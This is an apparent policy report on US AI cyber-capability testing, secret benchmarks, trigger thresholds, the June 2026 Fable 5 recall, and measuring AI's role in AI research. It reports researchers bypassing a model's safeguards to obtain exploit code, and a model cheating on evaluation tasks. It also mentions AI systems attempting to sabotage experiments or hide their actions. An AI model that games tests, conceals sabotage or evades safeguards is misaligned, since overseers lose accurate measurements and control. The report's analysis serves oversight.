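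The centre's new name, CAISSI, probably includes "Super Intelligence" because of a presidential order that the executive branch use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes that order and a new task force to coordinate policy. The new name alone does not show that the centre's duties have changed.

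A change in whom the staff report to could matter more. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the AP story published by ABC News, cited two anonymous former officials who said the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings that displease the technology industry. Others hope that closer ties to the president will bring the centre more influence and money.

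Close ties to government are not necessarily the problem. The UK's AISI has them too, and Transformer notes that AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. But AISI publishes many of its results, which would make it easier for outsiders to notice if ministers pressured it. Outsiders have no such protection when the reporting line is informal and the results are unpublished.

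The centre's budget also limits what it can do. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget according to the AP. Transformer puts the 2026 figure at about $15 million by counting half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund, and says AISI has almost six times as much. Both figures are far below the $84 million the Institute for Progress wanted. A bill before the House would raise the budget to $20 million and write the centre's duties into law, so that a hostile administration could not easily abolish it.

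### Why keep a cyber benchmark secret?

The risk of contamination is a reason to keep a benchmark's tasks secret, but not everything about the test. ARC Prize hides its tasks but publishes its scoring rule, as does NIST in its blind tests.

Publishing the tasks in a cyber test could also help attackers. A realistic task might use an unpatched flaw in a program that hospitals run, or copy a technique that the NSA has seen a foreign intelligence service use. Publishing the flaw would give criminals a target, and publishing the technique would reveal what the NSA can detect. No university could build such a test, which is a good reason to involve the NSA.

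A secret threshold is also harder to game. If a company knew that solving 60% of the tasks would trigger government scrutiny, it could stop improving its prompts when the model reached 58%. Officials can also change a secret threshold quickly. Cairncross told security experts that a conventional regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours" after the process that created it. He was exaggerating, but when the EU revises its threshold, the period for objections alone can last up to six months.

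Events in late 2026 show what the government is trying to protect. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared China might steal it.

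The NSA then issued a public warning and told companies how to move to stronger encryption. OpenAI and Anthropic followed with a joint statement that they had found weaknesses in some of the encryption protecting the internet. The NSA and the companies published the conclusion and the advice without the mathematics. The NSA could handle its benchmark similarly, keeping the tasks classified but announcing, for example, that a new class of model can break into well-defended networks.

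### What can go wrong without an outside check

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, leaving no outsider able to catch a mistake.

Some mistakes would happen by chance. Suppose the benchmark has 40 tasks, as Cybench does, and the NSA designates any model that solves at least 60% of them. A model that would solve 55% of such tasks in the long run has about a 32% chance of solving 24 or more and being designated. With 400 independent tasks, the chance would fall below 3%. A developer that knew the number of tasks could at least argue that a narrow result was unreliable.

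Other mistakes could come from the test setup. A higher token limit raised AISI's estimate of the best cyber time horizon from about two hours to 14. If the NSA set its threshold at eight hours, the token limit alone could decide whether it designated a model. Faults such as the missing files in the international Network's tests could also distort a score. The NSA has many skilled staff, but they may share assumptions that an outsider would question.

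The NSA is also a customer for AI models. Defense One, citing *The New York Times*, reported that the agency was experimentally using a version of Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Designating a model gives the NSA a claim to early access, so the agency has some reason to set the threshold low, though there is no evidence that it has done so.

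Five Democrats in the U.S. Senate (2026) asked the administration in August for the public standards it uses to restrict a model and the names of the agencies that decide. They asked whether outside experts could take part in the benchmarking, and how a company could present evidence or appeal. They also asked how officials distinguish an isolated way around a model's safeguards from a capability that is unacceptable in itself. A benchmark of hacking ability measures the capability but not how easily a stranger could use it, so a model could cross the threshold and still be fairly safe to sell.

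The senators offered to accept a classified annex, which is a sensible compromise. They also argued that unpredictable restrictions drive customers towards Chinese models. This is plausible, but their evidence was thin. They mentioned that a Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the action against Anthropic.

In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warned that the framework would leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to identify the risks. The exclusion of open-weight models has since created one such gap. The briefing also warned that collecting sensitive details of models and cyber threats in federal systems would create an attractive target for hackers. Secrecy does not remove that risk, and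 may increase the damage if foreign agencies obtain the stolen tasks while American researchers still cannot see them.

The order did not define its key term, "covered frontier model", or provide new money. The Congressional Research Service thought it was unclear which organisations should do the technical work and with what resources. The NSA could in principle draw on CAISI's methods and staff, but CAISI is a weak partner because it has only $10 million and no permanent director.

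### Assessors, auditors and public tests

The Federation of American Scientists proposes separating the two roles by bringing in federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which work for the government under long-term agreements. These centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI companies for money. They would carry out the assessments, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. The government already divides the work this way when it approves cloud computing services.

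This is the easiest proposal to carry out, since it would let outsiders see the classified tasks without making them public. But the centres are independent only of AI companies, not of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them, and they already work with the agencies they would be checking. They would probably catch a broken task or a bad margin of error. They would be less likely to object publicly if officials spared a favoured company, and classification might prevent them from objecting at all in public. Checking every result would also take time out of a 30-day review, but having the centres check the benchmark before the NSA uses it instead would avoid most of the delay.

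The same proposal would have NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. This deserves support whatever happens to the benchmark. Publishing a rule that a regional power company qualifies for early access would not reveal how the NSA tests models, and it would make favouritism easier to detect.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a more ambitious plan, in which a federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Companies now test their own models or choose who tests them, so an auditor that wants more work has a reason to be lenient. The plan relies on private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have, according to the paper, weakened the independence of federal agencies. Executive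 Order 14409 creates a different clearinghouse, for sharing information about software flaws.

Assigning auditors would remove the worst conflict of interest. The opt-in fee is weaker, because the companies with the most to hide could stay out, as they can with the NSA's framework. Accreditation also requires agreed standards for competent evaluation, and the EU has found that this profession is still developing. Most private auditors would also lack clearance to see the classified tests, so the clearinghouse would be a better check on companies' claims than on the NSA's.

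Jake Taylor, who helped to set up the federal AI safety effort at NIST in 2023, wants public tests alongside the classified ones. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) argues that CAISI should publish a set of evaluations showing what a system does reliably, where it fails and how much remains unmeasured. Taylor also wants these tests to include formal reasoning checks, and wants federal agencies to buy AI systems only with evidence that they have passed. Taylor now runs a company, Axiomatic AI, and has a commercial interest in the debate, since companies that can supply this kind of verification would gain from both requirements.

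Taylor responds to the fear that openness would help adversaries by arguing that cryptographers settled the matter decades ago. The algorithms that protect federal systems are public, and experts trust them because anyone can try to break them. The comparison works for a benchmark's methods but not for its test items. A good cipher stays secure when everyone knows how it works, because only the key is secret. But a benchmark loses its value when developers have seen the questions, and a cyber task may be dangerous to publish. The NSA could follow the cryptographers' principle by keeping the tasks secret, like a key, and publishing the rest.

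Taylor also wants government engineers to work inside AI companies, and regards their absence as the main mistake of 2023. The engineers could measure a model during training, as chipmakers test a wafer at every step instead of only at the end. They would also learn how to get the best performance from each model, which outside testers often fail to do. The risk is that engineers who work with a company's staff every day come to see its problems as the company does. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body that AI companies would fund. Taylor similarly objects that this would place "the measurement inside the institutions being measured".

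Federal purchasing is probably the most promising part of the plan. Since 1995 NIST has run a programme that validates encryption products, and Taylor credits it with creating a market for trustworthy ones. Agencies could try the same with AI in a few contracts. But Taylor would start the public tests with biological defence, child safety and ways to trace synthetic material, because NIST already has groups of experts in those fields, so the cyber threshold would remain unchecked for some time. The NSA could let others judge the threshold by publishing the number of tasks, the scoring rule, the token limit and the margin of error, none of which would help anyone break into a network.

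## From a measured trend to a policy decision

A government can use a measure of AI capability to respond to what models can do now, to prepare for what they are projected to do, or to commit in advance to a specific step if they reach a certain score. For example, a health ministry that wants to protect hospitals from AI-assisted hacking can order urgent repairs if models on sale can already break into the systems its hospitals run. If they can't yet but are improving steadily, the ministry can estimate when they will be able to and start replacing old equipment. It can also write a rule now that hospitals must disconnect certain machines from the internet as soon as any public model passes a specified test.

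If officials act on the current level of AI capability, they need only one good measurement, but by then the danger has arrived. A projection gives them more time, but it may be wrong. A trigger, which sets off a planned response when a test result crosses a threshold, needs no forecast. Someone must first choose the threshold, and officials must then keep running the test and have the response ready.

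### How much time a trend leaves

AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. Suppose a legislature wants new duties for AI companies to be in force before a model can do the same with eight-hour tasks. Eight hours is 480 minutes, so the horizon has to double about five times:

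log₂(480 / 16) = log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9

Multiplying 4.9 by the doubling time gives the time available. The last column assumes that the law takes two and a half years to pass and come into force.

| Doubling time | Origin of the estimate | Time until 8 hours | The law arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | AISI, November 2025 | 39 months | 9 months early |
| 5.0 months | AISI's highest figure with one model left out | 25 months | 5 months late |
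| 4.7 months | AISI, February 2026 | 23 months | 7 months late |
| 4.2 months | METR's software tasks | 21 months | 9 months late |
| 4.1 months | AISI's lowest figure with one model left out | 20 months | 10 months late |
| 2.9 months | AISI's trend if it was 60% steeper, as with a higher token limit | 14 months | 16 months late |

The law arrives in time only if the doubling time is longer than about 6.1 months (30 / 4.9). A legislator who looked at AISI's estimate in November 2025 would have concluded that there was enough time, but by February the estimate would have led them to the opposite conclusion.

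Reaching eight hours takes almost five doublings, so an error of one month in the doubling time moves the date by almost five months. An error in the starting level isn't multiplied in this way. If Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 32 minutes, models would reach eight hours one doubling earlier, which is 4.7 or eight months depending on the doubling time used.

Other sources of error, such as experts' guesses at how long a task takes, would widen the range of 4.1 to 5.0 months. Outsiders also lost three of the 23 months because AISI made its 4.7-month estimate internally in February but didn't publish it until May.

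A law can take longer than the two and a half years assumed here. The EU's AI Act took about 39 months from proposal to entry into force, and its duties for general-purpose models began a year after that. A law that took this long would have been late even at the November rate.

### Why the trend is not a forecast

AISI warns that its curve "is not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". The causes of past progress may change, and models soon improved faster than even the faster estimate. By July 2026, AISI put the best 80% horizon at roughly two hours with its original token limit, and at 14 hours with a limit 20 times as high. At the February rate, the almost three doublings from 16 minutes to two hours would have taken about 14 months, but models made them in ten months at most. A legislature worried about attackers with large budgets would look to the higher limit, at which models had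 already passed the eight-hour level.

Analysts can agree about the results and still disagree about whether a trend has broken. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger thezvi argued that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was not a break after accounting for its larger size and the time that had passed, but that the renewed ability to build larger models was effectively a break in itself. If that is right, progress over the next few years depends on whether companies can keep making models larger. That depends on chips and money, which test scores don't measure.

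Gradual acceleration matters less over so short a period. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, as in the OECD's fastest scenario, the 23 months would shrink to 19. Using the earlier doubling-time estimate of eight months instead of 4.7 would change the result much more.

A legislature can avoid depending on the forecast by passing the law early and letting a measured trigger start the duties. The trigger has to be below the dangerous level, because companies and agencies need time to respond:

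trigger level = dangerous level / 2^(*R* / *D*)

*R* is the time the response takes and *D* is the doubling time. If the dangerous level is eight hours and the response takes six months, the trigger should be about 4.8 hours if the doubling time is eight months, and about 3.3 hours if it is 4.7 months. These figures assume smooth progress, but companies release models one at a time, and a single release could jump from below the trigger to above the dangerous level. A lower trigger would protect against such jumps but would also apply to a larger number of harmless models.

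### False alarms and missed changes

A false alarm can cost a company sales and keep a useful model from its customers, some of whom would have used it to find flaws in their own systems. It also makes people slower to believe the next warning. Missing a real change can leave hospitals and power companies open to attacks they had no time to prepare for, and some of the damage from such attacks is permanent.

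Suppose officials test 100 models, ten of which are dangerous. Harmless models score 40 on average and dangerous ones 60. Scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. The last two columns show the total loss from all errors, where one false alarm counts as one unit.

| Threshold | False alarms | Dangerous models missed | Cost if a miss is 5 times as bad | Cost if a miss is 20 times as bad |
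|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 27.8 | 0.7 | 31 | 41 |
| 50 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 22 | 46 |
| 55 | 6.0 | 3.1 | 21 | 68 |

If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, thresholds of 50 and 55 are about equally good. If it is 20 times as bad, 45 is the best of the three, even though almost a third of the harmless models would set off an alarm. The error columns can be filled in using statistics, but someone has to judge how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

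Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas a more precise test reduces both. With a standard deviation of 5 instead of 10, a threshold of 50 would produce two false alarms and miss a dangerous model only about once in every four such rounds of testing.

The right threshold also depends on what it triggers. If crossing it leads to a week of extra testing, a false alarm does little harm and the threshold can be low. If crossing it leads to a product recall, officials should set the threshold higher or insist on a second test.

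### Mythos Preview and the exploit trend

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. No law required this, and the government had not yet set a threshold for such models. Anthropic based its decision on the model's capability level, which it had measured itself. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a briefing from the think tank IAPS, urged policymakers to treat both the model and the accelerating trend as a national security risk.

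The British institute, AISI, also tested the model and described it in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* as a step up at a time when cyber results were already improving fast. The best public source on the size of the step is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review published in June 2026. Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five.

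The index mostly measures exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. A ministry that planned its defences around the trend would have had about seven months less time than it expected.

In April the jump was harder to see. Some testers had only an early version of the model, which scored about the same as GPT-5.5, and the two also looked similar on older, nearly saturated benchmarks. Harder tests, such as ExploitBench, appeared later. A legal trigger based on the older benchmarks might have treated the two models alike.

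It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding unknown flaws. At 21 organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, so the organisations were also searching much harder. Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer of curl saw no evidence that the model found more than earlier tools had.

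Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in searching for flaws probably comes more from judging which ones are serious and raising fewer false alarms. Finding flaws and exploiting them have different consequences for policy. If AI mainly gets better at exploiting known flaws, the most urgent step is to install security updates faster. If it gets better at finding unknown ones, software makers also need help handling a large number of repairs.

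### The order of June 2026

Two months later the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. The order did not cover Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners.

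Anthropic received the order at 5:21pm on Friday 12 June. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it blocked access for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it.

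The government published neither the order nor its reasons. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the legal basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. This law lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activities that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department had often used this power to restrict shipments of chip equipment to China, but never so broadly.

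The evidence was a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The two sides disagree about how serious this was.

Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. A senior official said Anthropic had not taken the government's concerns seriously. A source close to the company replied that officials had given no details on the first call and asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

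Anthropic tested the claim by giving the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. If these results are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere, and the order was a false alarm. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government has released nothing that would let outsiders check the results.

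If the alarm was false, the recall did a lot of harm. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the recalled model, and Reuters' *US order cutting access to Anthropic’s AI models sparks criticism* (2026) reported criticism from both supporters and opponents of AI regulation. The government had some reason to act before it was sure, since attackers could have used a real bypass while officials were still checking. But testers could probably have done the most important check, giving the same tasks to a few other models, over a weekend. A short, limited restriction during that check would have done much less harm than an open-ended recall.

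Officials had told Anthropic that the release would be the first test case for the executive order of 2 June, according to Fox Business. But the order's cyber threshold did not exist yet, so Fable 5 had no agreed score to exceed.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a first group of American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that there were more than 100 of them. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new safety filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

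The filter is an example of a shifted threshold. Anthropic already blocked many requests that were probably harmless to miss fewer dangerous ones, and it had made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The new filter blocks ordinary programming work even more often.

Anthropic also agreed to cooperate more closely with the government. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wrote that the company would look for security risks itself, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the suspension might affect companies' willingness to comply with the executive order's voluntary scheme.

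Anthropic argued that governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a bypass, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft has four criteria: how much more the bypass lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. Applying the first criterion would probably have settled the June dispute within days.

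One weakness of the scale as a basis for government action is that it measures danger relative to tools that are already widely available. If several companies released equally dangerous models in the same month, a bypass of any one of them would score low because attackers could use the others. Officials would therefore also need an absolute measure of capability. They would also want to help set the scores at which they act, since the companies drafting the scale sell the models it would be used to assess.

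### When developers aim at the measure

Once a score has consequences, people start trying to improve the score itself. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments use them for control.

Suppose a costly duty applied to models that reached an eight-hour cyber horizon, measured with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. A developer could avoid the duty without breaking any rule by training its model to reason at greater length, so that it ran out of tokens on the official test. Customers who allowed the model more tokens would lose nothing. Officials could prevent this by testing at several token limits and using the highest result.

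A score can also mislead without any such plan. Developers train models by rewarding success, and a model may learn to get the reward without doing the task. According to the Center for AI Safety, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on METR's software tasks than any public model it had previously tested with the same setup. If testers miss the cheating, they overestimate the model's ability and may set off a false alarm.

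Tax economists look for evasion by checking whether unusually many incomes fall just below a tax threshold. Officials could check AI models' scores for the same pattern, but it would take a long time to appear because there are only a few frontier models a year.

Officials can also check their measure against one that carries no legal consequences. The Remote Labor Index, for instance, gives AI systems projects that are typical of real remote work. The best model completed 2.5% of them to a professional standard in October 2025, and Fable 5 completed 16.1% the following summer. If official scores levelled off just below a threshold while results like these kept rising, officials would have good reason to examine their test.

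### Measuring AI's part in AI research

All these calculations would change if AI began to speed up AI research, because doubling times would shrink. AI companies hold most of the evidence on whether this is happening.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development. Some parts were becoming automated, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) added that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and investment.

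Six weeks later, the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a rather different impression. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reported his view that AI systems had helped to improve their successors, and that this was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and in how quickly they appeared. Google released four of them between 13 October and 18 November.

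Both statements may be true. The report assessed Argon, the first of the four, and Kavukcuoglu was speaking after the last. AI can also speed up one part of research much more than research as a whole. Suppose programming takes up 40% of a researcher's time and AI makes it five times as fast. The same work then takes 60 + 8 = 68% of the time it used to, so research goes about 1.5 times as fast. Even if programming took no time at all, research would go only 1.7 times as fast.

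For the same reason, the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of acceleration. Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration even though AI was writing most of its production code. Companies like to quote the share anyway, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a figure of more than 80% for May 2026.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) proposed 14 better measures in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. One is the computing power needed to reach a fixed test score. If it normally halves every year and then falls by three quarters in a single year, research has probably sped up, whatever the cause. Another is the share of research spending that goes to computing instead of staff, which should rise as AI replaces people. It would also rise if chips became more expensive, which is one reason Chan and colleagues want officials to read several measures together.

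Some other measures concern human control of the research. Companies would record how often AI takes part in important decisions, such as whether to start a large training run, and how often an AI system tries to sabotage an experiment or hide what it has done. They would also compare how much AI helps safety teams with how much it helps other teams. If it helped other teams more, companies could develop new capabilities faster than the safeguards for them.

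Companies have little reason to publish most of this. Spending on computing can reveal a company's strategy, and a count of attempted sabotage is bad publicity. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with industry-wide totals. They suggest four measures: AI's role in important decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, how companies divide their computing power among activities, and the share of spending that goes to computing.

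Industry totals would protect commercial secrets, but they would hide what officials most need to see. If one of the few frontier companies automated its research and pulled ahead, the average might barely move. It would be better for each company to report separately to a government office with secure systems, which would then publish the totals. The office would also have to inspect some underlying records, because a company that feared new restrictions could classify its spending or incidents in whatever way looked safest.

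There may not be time to wait for a law. OpenAI is aiming for a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026). That is 15 months away, and the law in the earlier example would take twice as long. Voluntary agreements could start sooner, but the commitments Anthropic made in June, which cover early access to models, safeguards and joint security research, do not include figures on how much of the company's own research is now done by AI.
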